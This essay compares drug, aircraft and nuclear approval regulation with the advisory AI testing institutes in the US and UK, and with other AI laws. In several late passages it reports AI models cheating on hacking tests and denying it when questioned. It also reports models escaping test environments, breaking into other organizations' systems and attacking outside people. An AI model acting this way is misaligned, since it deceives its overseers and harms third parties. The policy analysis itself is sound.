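# Drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators as models for upgrading AI safety institutes

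## How drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators came to approve products before use

Under approval regulation, a company must test a product and may not go ahead with it until a regulator has judged the results and given permission. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates new medicines this way, as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does aircraft and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does reactors. No US or UK agency has that power over the most capable AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and an institute inside the US Commerce Department evaluate those models, but they test by agreement with the companies and can only advise. Proposals for an AI regulator like the FDA, FAA or NRC date from 2017 and multiplied in 2023.

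### Testing joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as a system in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may take all of that step, part of it, or none. (Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA.) Their definition is narrower than "FDA-style regulation", which people use to mean almost any strict rule. If the regulator didn't require tests, a firm might get a license just by paying a fee, and if the regulator couldn't refuse permission, the firm would only have to run tests and perhaps report them.

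The phrase "some further step" is broader than it needs to be for drugs. An earlier draft of *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) mentioned only experiments before a product goes to market. The published version covers any later activity, which matters for AI because of the risk of theft. Nobody is likely to steal and use a drug that failed in trials, but thieves can copy a trained AI model before its developer releases it. A regulator might therefore want its veto earlier, perhaps before a large training run begins.

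Many familiar kinds of regulation fall outside the definition. The FDA, for example, mostly inspects food rather than approving it. Disclosure rules leave the decision with the company. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, developers of certain powerful models had to report test results to the government, but they did not need its permission based on those results. If an audit finds that a company has broken a standard, the product can stay on sale unless someone has the power to stop it. Regulators impose fines after the violation, and large technology firms often include them in their annual budgets, as the AI Now Institute, a research group, observed in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). Liability comes later still, because an injured person must show in court what caused the injury. Carpenter and Ezell do not treat these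 methods as rivals to approval. In medicine, they all operate at once, with some friction.

A regulator's power to veto a product changes what companies do long before the regulator makes a decision. Regulators usually want more evidence than a firm would demand of itself, so the firm runs more tests, and runs them the way the regulator prefers. Most of the system's cost comes from those tests rather than from the decision. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, partly because of patents, so a company with one approved drug will soon seek approval for another and has good reason to keep the regulator's good opinion.

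A regulator has less leverage over a company once it has approved the company's product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count by Moore and Furberg, who found that five years after the FDA's 2008 drug approvals, companies had fulfilled 26 of the 85 commitments to further study they had made at approval. The AI Now Institute likewise says the FDA's power peaks just before a product enters the market. It also cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's argument that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

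### The elixir and the drug laws

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 set purity and labeling rules and let federal officials inspect medicines already on the market and remove bad ones. It gave no one the power to block a new drug before it was sold, although a 1902 law had created something close to that power for vaccines. By the 1930s the FDA's staff had put together an exhibit of harmful or useless products that were legal under the Act. *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's official history, says the exhibit included a worthless diabetes cure, an eyelash dye that blinded at least one woman, and a tonic containing radium. A bill to replace the Act sat in Congress for five years.

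In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had until then taken safely as a tablet or powder. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally found in antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981). Nobody checked whether it was poisonous, and the law did not require anyone to. Massengill sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide", starting in early September.

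Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys. More than 100 people in 15 states died after being ill for one to three weeks, and many of the victims were children with sore throats. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the death toll at 105. Doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, alerted the American Medical Association on October 11, and its laboratory identified the poison. The FDA heard three days later from a physician in New York and assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search for the drug. They questioned 200 salesmen and went through 20,000 sales slips at one business alone.

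Selling a toxic medicine was not illegal at the time. The inspectors could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it contained none. Ballentine writes that the FDA would have had no case if Massengill had labeled it a "solution". The agency's commissioner, Walter Campbell, complained publicly of having to proceed on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding".

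The recall went remarkably well, which makes the episode a strong argument for approval before sale. Searchers recovered 234 gallons and a pint of the 240 gallons Massengill had made and distributed, or nearly 98 percent. The six gallons or so that they missed, most of which patients had presumably drunk before the search began, caused all the deaths. Quicker enforcement might have saved some of these people, but a few simple animal tests before sale would have saved nearly all of them. Even a look at the medical journals would have turned up reports of kidney damage from the solvent.

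The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which President Franklin Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938, required manufacturers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Act also gave the FDA formal authority to inspect factories and let it seek injunctions. Until then the FDA had mostly confiscated adulterated drugs, but it now spent more and more of its effort overseeing the evaluation of new drugs.

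The FDA's veto was still incomplete, because a drug could go on sale if the agency failed to object within 60 days. Congress changed this in October 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad. The bill grew out of hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver opened in 1959 over drug prices and extravagant advertising, and he added provisions drafted by the FDA once thalidomide was in the news, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012). The amendments required a maker to prove with well-controlled clinical studies that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to approve the drug before anyone could market it. The agency also had to review the drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. American drug regulation arguably did not fully fit Carpenter and Ezell's definition until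 the 1962 law. Congress extended the approach to the riskiest medical devices in 1976.

Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *New drugs*, nobody may introduce a new drug into interstate commerce unless an approved application for it is in effect.

### Aircraft and reactors

Aviation companies asked the federal government to regulate them. In the early 1920s pilots flew a few hundred feet up so they could follow roads and railways, and landed at night by the light of bonfires. Deaths were frequent. According to the FAA's brief history, industry leaders thought the airplane would never reach its commercial potential unless the federal government improved and maintained safety standards. Congress responded by passing the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which put the Secretary of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft.

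Disasters then moved responsibility for aviation safety from one agency to another. A 1931 crash killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach, and one in 1935 killed a US senator. In 1938 Congress gave aviation safety to a new independent authority. On June 30, 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, and two more collisions, between civil and military aircraft, followed in the spring of 1958, the FAA notes in *Recognizing 67 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*. That August, with jet airliners about to enter service in the United States, President Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act, which replaced the laws of 1926 and 1938 and created the Federal Aviation Agency, renamed the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967. The Grand Canyon collision, though, exposed a weakness in air traffic control and had little to do with how the airplanes were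 designed or tested. By then the federal government had been certifying aircraft for three decades.

Today the FAA issues several certificates under the aviation safety chapter of the U.S. Code. A type certificate approves a design, and every aircraft built to that design relies on it. A production certificate covers manufacture. An airworthiness certificate covers an individual aircraft, and the Code's *Prohibitions and exemption* section bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft in air commerce without one.

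Civilian nuclear power in the United States has never had an unregulated period. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), but commercial nuclear power became possible only with a second Atomic Energy Act, which Eisenhower signed on August 30, 1954. That law let private companies into the industry and set up the system for regulating them. It passed before any commercial plant existed, so it was not a response to an accident at one. Section 101 prohibits making, possessing or using a reactor without a license. The AEC had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and after years of criticism Congress split the two jobs in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation when it opened on January 19, 1975.

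The NRC's *History* treats the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979, as the moment when the debate over reactor safety stopped being hypothetical. About half of one reactor's core melted. Licenses had already been required for 25 years, but the accident led the NRC to pay far more attention to operator training and to small equipment failures that can grow into severe ones.

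The three bans apply at different stages. Without approval, a drug cannot be shipped, an aircraft cannot be flown, and a reactor cannot be possessed. Anyone who wants to copy the approval model for AI has to choose among these stages, and much of the disagreement over AI licensing is about that choice.

### From algorithms to frontier models

The law professor Ryan Calo argued in 2014 for a Federal Robotics Commission. Andrew Tutt, a US Department of Justice lawyer writing in a personal capacity, built on that idea in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) and chose the drug regulator as the model. He starts from the fact that engineers train machine-learning systems rather than program them line by line, so they often cannot predict or explain how the systems fail. For example, IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy! but answered "Toronto" to a question about US cities. Its engineers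 had several explanations but could not tell which was right.

Researchers often do not understand how a drug works either, and rely on trials to show that it is effective and what harm it does. Tutt's agency would let a company sell certain complex and dangerous algorithms only after it had shown that they were safe and effective for their intended use, and that it would take adequate measures against harmful misuse. He doubted that the courts could handle the harm from these algorithms, which might be slow to appear, or rare and grave, and hard to trace to anyone responsible. He also wanted a single agency to cover all of them, because the same algorithm might one day drive a car and fly an airplane.

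Tutt relies heavily on the FDA's history. He argues that because each crisis brought the agency more power, it makes sense to build an AI agency before an AI crisis comes. The aviation and nuclear histories support him better. Congress created approval regimes in 1926 and 1954, though no one disaster had forced it to act. But both industries stood to gain, aviation from public confidence in flying and nuclear power from access to technology that the government had kept to itself.

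Tutt was writing about self-driving cars, surgery and power grids. By 2023 attention had moved to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving such models, gives GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1 as examples. The most capable models then cost more than $100 million each to train. Carpenter and Ezell describe frontier systems as general in purpose, expensive to develop, open to misuse, and capable of causing harm across a whole society. Tutt's scheme does not fit general-purpose models well, because they have no particular intended use to test them against.

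The phrase "FDA for AI" became widely known through the US Senate. On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Judiciary subcommittee that he would form a new agency to license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the license away. He also wanted specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, and audits by independent experts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime" that would weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Altman's revocable license would cover the developer's whole effort, which makes it closer to a reactor license than to a drug approval, while Marcus focused on the moment of release. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework that included licensing.

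Opponents organized quickly. In *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, published on the R Street Institute's website, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson warned that licensing could cause technological stagnation and end America's lead in computing. The AI Now Institute, which favors strong regulation, raised a different objection. It thinks the FDA's methods suit particular applications of AI, where someone can check whether a product does what its maker claims. But it doubts that testers could ever list in advance the possible harms of the general models underlying those applications, and suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

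*Certified Safe* argues instead for copying the FAA, partly for practical reasons. Developers all train frontier models in roughly the same sequence of stages, so a regulator knows where to put its checkpoints, and few companies can afford to build such models. Nuclear comparisons are also common, but many concern weapons, arms races and treaties. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four areas, only one of which was domestic safety regulation.

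### What the drug regime depends on

Carpenter and Ezell wrote their paper because they found the debate full of vague metaphors. They ask what has to be true for approval regulation to work, draw their answers from biomedicine, and mention reactors only in passing.

Approval before use requires an identifiable product. In medicine this is the molecule, more than the company, and the law helped to define it by creating categories such as the "investigational new drug". A regulator can also pool evidence from thousands of patients only if they all took the same substance. The regulator must also know who the firms are. Few serious drug developers stay hidden, because development is expensive and a company that wants a patent has to claim its molecule publicly.

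The tests must also be able to measure the risk. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage. Many drugs strain the liver, so regulators know to look there. Doctors have standard ways to measure the injury, and harms tend to show up often enough in the required tests for statisticians to estimate how likely they are. The list of things that could go wrong with a drug is manageable in practice, though endless in theory.

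The regulator also has to be able to see what companies do during development and testing. Any drug under study in the United States must have a registered status with the FDA, and hospitals, funders and outside statisticians all take part in trials, which makes a secret trial hard to run. In the mathematical models of approval that Carpenter and others have published since 2004, the regulator sees every experiment. In practice, companies do withhold some trial records, but Carpenter and Ezell think the simplification captures much of how the system works. Unapproved sales are also hard to hide, because patients want their insurers to pay, and insurers pay for listed products from recognized providers. Dietary supplements and home-grown cannabis are exceptions.

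Finally, the ban must be enforceable, which requires a way to detect violations and an organization to punish for them. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that enforcement is easier in an industry with few firms, perhaps an oligopoly, though they say nobody has proved it.

Nuclear licensing suggests that the requirement for measurable risk is weaker than it seems, since an approval regime can evidently run without large samples. There have never been thousands of comparable reactor accidents from which to calculate a probability. According to the NRC, the industry, its critics and Congress fought bitterly over the chance of a major accident, among other questions, as plant construction boomed in the late 1960s and early 1970s. The AEC went on issuing licenses. Nuclear regulators did have a clear idea of the outcome to prevent, a massive release of radiation. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI regulators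 have even that, because the worst harms may be ones that nobody has yet imagined. They consider this, together with the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions on developers, the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI.

Carpenter and Ezell caution readers against taking their analysis as proof that AI can never meet the conditions. New policies or changes in the industry could supply some of what is missing. For instance, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies renting out the machines may be able to notice it, which would make secret development harder. Drug regulators did not begin with everything in place either. The 1906 law contained no veto, and the methods of the modern clinical trial developed alongside the FDA over most of a century. But Carpenter and Ezell see a serious problem with letting AI regulation develop that slowly. If the most severe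 harms came first, the resulting situation might be hard to escape.

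## What government AI institutes can and cannot do today

Federal inspectors under the 1906 drug law could take a bad medicine off the market but could not block a new one. The American and British AI institutes have neither power over AI models. They study models that a developer lends them or that anyone can download, and report their findings to the developer, the government and sometimes the public, but the developer decides how to respond.

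### The American institute and its three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST is not a regulator, and companies are free to ignore the methods it publishes, so the new institute inherited no power over companies. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart also evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the two governments' first joint evaluation, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*.

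Under the Trump administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which still tests models. NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's main point of contact with the government for testing. At an awards ceremony on May 27, 2025, Lutnick said that people want to know whether someone has checked a model, then added, "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

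The second renaming reflects President Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" more than a change in policy. On September 22, 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that US documents would switch to "Super Intelligence", and a week later he ordered the executive branch to use the new term as far as the law allows (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

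NIST lists the institute's tasks on its official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISSI signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on hacking, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, looks for backdoors (hidden behavior that an outsider could trigger) and helps industry write voluntary standards. The list does not include the power to demand access to a model or block its release. One listed task is to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. That duty would be awkward for a regulator, as promoting nuclear power was for the Atomic Energy Commission.

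Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Taft, lists them with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had already submitted models. Participation is wide for a voluntary scheme, but CAISI gets access to an unreleased model only if its developer chooses to share it, and a company that disliked the results could legally stop taking part.

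CAISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's agreement, because the developer has published the model's trained parameters for anyone to download. It evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, NIST reports, and later GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. However, any warning about such a model comes after it is already in circulation.

CAISI comes closest to acting as a gatekeeper in federal purchasing. It has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. Losing a customer as large as the government can hurt a developer, but the government's refusal to buy a model does not ban it.

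CAISSI also writes guidance. One draft, which NIST says is open for comment until February 22, 2027, covers ways to measure "uplift", the extra help a model gives someone attempting a task such as making a weapon. Drug companies follow the FDA's guidance closely because the agency will later rule on their applications, but AI developers can disregard CAISSI's without legal penalty.

### Executive Order 14409

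In May 2026 the White House was preparing an executive order that would ask developers for more time with their models. The draft proposed a 90-day government review before release. Officials postponed the signing ceremony planned for May 21 over worries about American competitiveness, and Trump signed a shorter version in private on June 2. According to Taft, that version cut the review window to 30 days.

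The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mostly about hacking. Its third section gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to set up a testing system. They had to build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Its director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".

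The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government then choose which partners will get it early, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defenses.

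Under the order, the government gets at most 30 days with the model before the developer releases it to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. Nobody has to make a decision when the 30 days end. The developer can go ahead whatever the testers think, whereas a drug company cannot sell a drug until the FDA approves it.

CAISSI has no assigned role in this section of the order. The three lead agencies must consult several offices, including the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST's director. The most sensitive hacking tests have therefore gone to an intelligence agency, while CAISSI keeps the unclassified evaluations, including those on biology and chemical weapons. Anyone who proposes turning "the AI institute" into an American regulator has to account for this split, and for the fact that the NSA decides which models matter.

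The section's last clause bars agencies from treating the section as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not bind Congress, and a later president could revoke the order, as Trump revoked Biden's.

A company that stays out faces no penalty. But in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and other lawyers at the firm Skadden expect that non-participants could find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources, or be chosen as trusted partners. They wrote this before the framework existed, but the incentives they describe are plausible, especially for developers that want to sell to the government.

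### A framework that nobody outside can read

US agencies finished a framework for voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities by the August 1 deadline, a White House official told reporters. The tests are meant to take place before a model's wider release, and talks on the next steps are under way, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House refused to disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start using the framework.

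After the White House met with technology companies on August 4, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan would exempt these models from review. If the final framework includes this exemption, the government will not review some of the models that are hardest to withdraw later. At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director would not name the participating companies, though a top official at the agency said it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

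The group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). CBS News reported that the White House still had not published the document on September 10. Within days, the government handed over 132 pages of records. Gary Marcus, who had asked the Senate for an FDA-like regime in 2023, received a copy. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), he wrote that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

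The order gives nobody a veto, so its text does not support Marcus's further claim that Trump is regulating AI through a secret system for evaluating which frontier models can be released, though what happens in private may differ. On December 6, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported on an NSA effort that was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime", amid growing alarm over encryption. If the agency can slow a developer down by private pressure, the developer bears some of the burden of approval regulation without a published standard, a deadline or an appeal. The public cannot tell whether the testing is strict or a formality. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a paper on strengthening the order, objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone.

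### The White House accord of September 29

By September, several developers had admitted that their models had got out of test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. Trump responded on September 29 with a pledge rather than a rule, signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

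*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should make sure models do not hack into systems. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems found.

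None of the four layers sends a report to CAISSI or any other agency, and the results go no further than the company's own board. A well-run bank organizes internal audit in much the same way. This setup may well catch problems, but the company that wants to release the model still judges whether it is ready.

The administration announced no means of enforcing the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as the administration choosing industry self-regulation while vaguely mentioning future laws, which keeps a tougher regime possible. Two signatories, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, called it a start, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as companies accepting responsibility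 for safety.

Congress did not seem close to passing a federal statute at the time. Duball reports that it was at an impasse and that Trump opposed a statute. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that consensus was elusive and that technological change had made an earlier House AI task force's recommendations obsolete.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether a model might act outside its operators' control, and how easily users can get past a developer's safeguards. Developers give the institute access to some models before release.

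UK AISI publishes much of its research, along with Inspect, the software it wrote for running evaluations. Some of its 2026 findings reflected badly on the companies that cooperate with it. In July it reported that all five frontier models it examined broke the rules on hacking exercises, and that most did not admit it when questioned (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A regulator that relied on test scores, in cybersecurity or any other field, would need to know that the model had achieved them without cheating.

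The next month, models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's own tests, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Unlike most aircraft crash tests, tests of AI agents can apparently endanger bystanders, so an AI regulator would have to contain its tests as well as judge them. In October, UK AISI published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models, which Daws (2026) covered in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. CAISSI has issued its own practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

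Levi and colleagues consider the British arrangement more institutionalized than the American framework. That seems fair of the institute's work, which has had a single home since 2023 and leaves a longer public record, but the two institutes have the same legal position. UK AISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, insist on more time, or stop a release. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the government promised to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, and several proposals would give the institute statutory powers, but it still tests by agreement with developers.

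Other British authorities do have powers that affect AI. Levi and colleagues point out that UK and EU data protection authorities may expect a company to consult them first when its own assessment shows a high remaining risk to individuals. This resembles preclearance, but it covers personal data and would do little about a model that can design a weapon.

### Laws that bind developers without approving models

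The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act puts duties on every provider of a general-purpose model and heavier ones on providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses such a risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

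Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had three powers that CAISI and UK AISI lack. It can demand documents. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to grant access, including to source code. It can also require the provider to fix a breach, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access.

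The EU's AI Act is a strong form of regulation, but it doesn't meet Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval. A provider that has done its own tests and paperwork can launch a model in Europe without waiting for the European Commission's verdict, and the model stays on sale unless the Commission finds a reason to act. A new drug, by contrast, can't be sold in the US until the FDA approves it.

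American states have written narrower laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on large developers, defined as those that also earn more than $500 million a year. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that includes a summary of those assessments. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

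New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have judged that risk first, and a court afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on terms that moved it toward California's disclosure rules, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, but none of the three states requires developers to get official permission before releasing a model.

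### After a bad test result

Suppose testers find, two weeks before a launch, that a new model can break into well-defended bank networks. In the United States, CAISSI or the NSA can tell the developer, which may add safeguards, postpone the launch or go ahead. If the NSA's director designates the model as covered, the developer is invited, but not ordered, to share it. Other government officials can decline to buy the model or can invoke other laws, including the export controls Washington used in June 2026, but CAISSI's finding does not oblige them to.

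UK AISI can report the same finding to the developer and to ministers, and may publish it. The developer has good reason to listen, because it would look terrible if the attack happened after a government laboratory had warned of it. But the institute depends on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model, so it has some reason to be careful about what it says publicly.

The finding has an indirect effect under California's law, which requires a large developer to follow its published risk framework. If the developer promised in that framework to hold back a model with such hacking ability but released it anyway, the attorney general could sue. But the developer writes the framework itself, and a vaguer one would give the state less to enforce. Private lawsuits may also follow if someone is hurt. OpenAI already faces a class action over an incident in which its AI hacked Hugging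 Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs don't accept the system's autonomy as a defense.

In the European Union, the Commission may respond to an adverse evaluation by holding talks with the provider and accepting commitments from it. If those fail and the evaluation has raised a serious, well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can make a binding demand that the provider add safeguards, restrict the model or recall it. By then the model will probably have been on sale for some time. The FDA's inspectors were able to collect nearly all of the Elixir Sulfanilamide, but if a provider has published a model's weights, a recall can stop only the provider's own distribution, and copies already downloaded will still work.

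## What must be submitted, and at which stage

Drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators review a product several times before anyone can buy or use it. The company submits a file, gets permission for one limited step, takes that step and returns with better evidence. Most proposals for AI focus on the release of a finished model, which the incidents of summer 2026 suggest is too late.

### Drugs

A company can study a new molecule in the laboratory and in animals without asking the FDA. Before giving it to people, the company must file an investigational new drug application. The application contains the results of animal toxicity tests, a description of what is in the drug and how it is made, the plan for the first trial, and the qualifications of the doctors who will run it. If the FDA doesn't order a "clinical hold" within 30 days, the trial may begin, provided that an ethics committee has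 also agreed. Until 1962, a company could also start selling a drug if the FDA didn't object in time, but Congress now requires the FDA's explicit approval for sales.

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and shows how the body handles the drug and what doses people can tolerate. In phase 2, doctors give the drug to as many as several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what the common side effects are. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand patients, enough to weigh the benefits against the risks and to write the label. The company sends the FDA each new trial plan before starting, but doesn't have to file a new application for each phase. It also reports serious unexpected side effects as they appear, and the FDA can halt the work at any point. The company and the FDA often meet after phase 2 to settle what phase 3 must show.

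The company then files its marketing application, which contains the animal studies, the human trials, data on individual patients, manufacturing details and a proposed label. It cannot sell the drug while the FDA reviews the application. Approval covers a particular product made in a particular way, for the uses on the label.

### Aircraft

An aircraft maker applies for a type certificate with little more than drawings and preliminary data. The FAA then fixes the certification basis, the list of requirements for that particular design. It starts from the published airworthiness standards and adds special conditions for features that those standards do not cover. The applicant then writes a certification plan, which sets out how it will show that the design meets each requirement, by calculation, ground test, flight test or inspection.

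Anyone may build a prototype, but the maker cannot fly it without an experimental airworthiness certificate. Federal rules also restrict test flights to areas over open water or thinly populated land, with light air traffic. FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches the drawings, because testing a different airplane would not provide evidence about the design. The company flies its own tests first and reports the results. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type inspection authorization, and FAA pilots can then take part in the official flight tests.

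The FAA issues the type certificate once the applicant has shown that the design meets every item. It examines the factory's quality system for a separate production certificate, and each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

### Reactors

On the older of two routes to a US reactor license, a power company first applies for a construction permit, submitting a preliminary safety analysis, an environmental report and a description of the site. The NRC judges the site and the main principles of the design while many details are still open. During construction the company files a final safety analysis, and it needs an operating license before it can load fuel. The drawback is that a company might spend billions of dollars on a plant and then fail to get the operating license.

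In 1989 the NRC added a route that settles more questions in advance. A reactor vendor can have a standard design certified before any customer orders it, and a power company can then apply for a combined license to build and operate a plant using that design. The license lists inspections and tests, with the results the plant must achieve. The operator cannot load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has passed. Unit 3 at the Vogtle plant in Georgia got its combined license in February 2012, and the NRC made that finding in August 2022.

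### Permission before the dangerous step

An untested drug is most dangerous to its first volunteers, and a prototype airplane to its test pilots and the people below. Regulators therefore get involved before the first dose or the first flight, long before the product is sold. They have little evidence at that stage, but the company is only asking to test the drug on a few dozen volunteers or make some flights over empty desert.

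Nuclear regulation goes further by requiring a construction permit before the site has any radioactive fuel that could melt down. The early review is useful because a reactor cannot be moved once it is built, and a regulator would find it hard to refuse a license for a finished plant that had cost billions. An AI regulator would face the same pressure if the government first saw a model after its developer had spent large sums training it.

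Testing may be the most dangerous early step in AI development. In July 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation of its models' hacking ability, an AI agent got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model the company had not yet released, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In August, models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked outside people and organizations during UK AISI's tests.

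A rule that applied only at release would not have covered the July incident. The August incident is more awkward for advocates of mandatory testing, because a government laboratory was running the tests. If the law forces developers to hand over dangerous models, the regulator needs a safe place to test them, much as the FAA needs somewhere to send prototypes. A coalition of advocacy groups drew the broader lesson in a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for models to be examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

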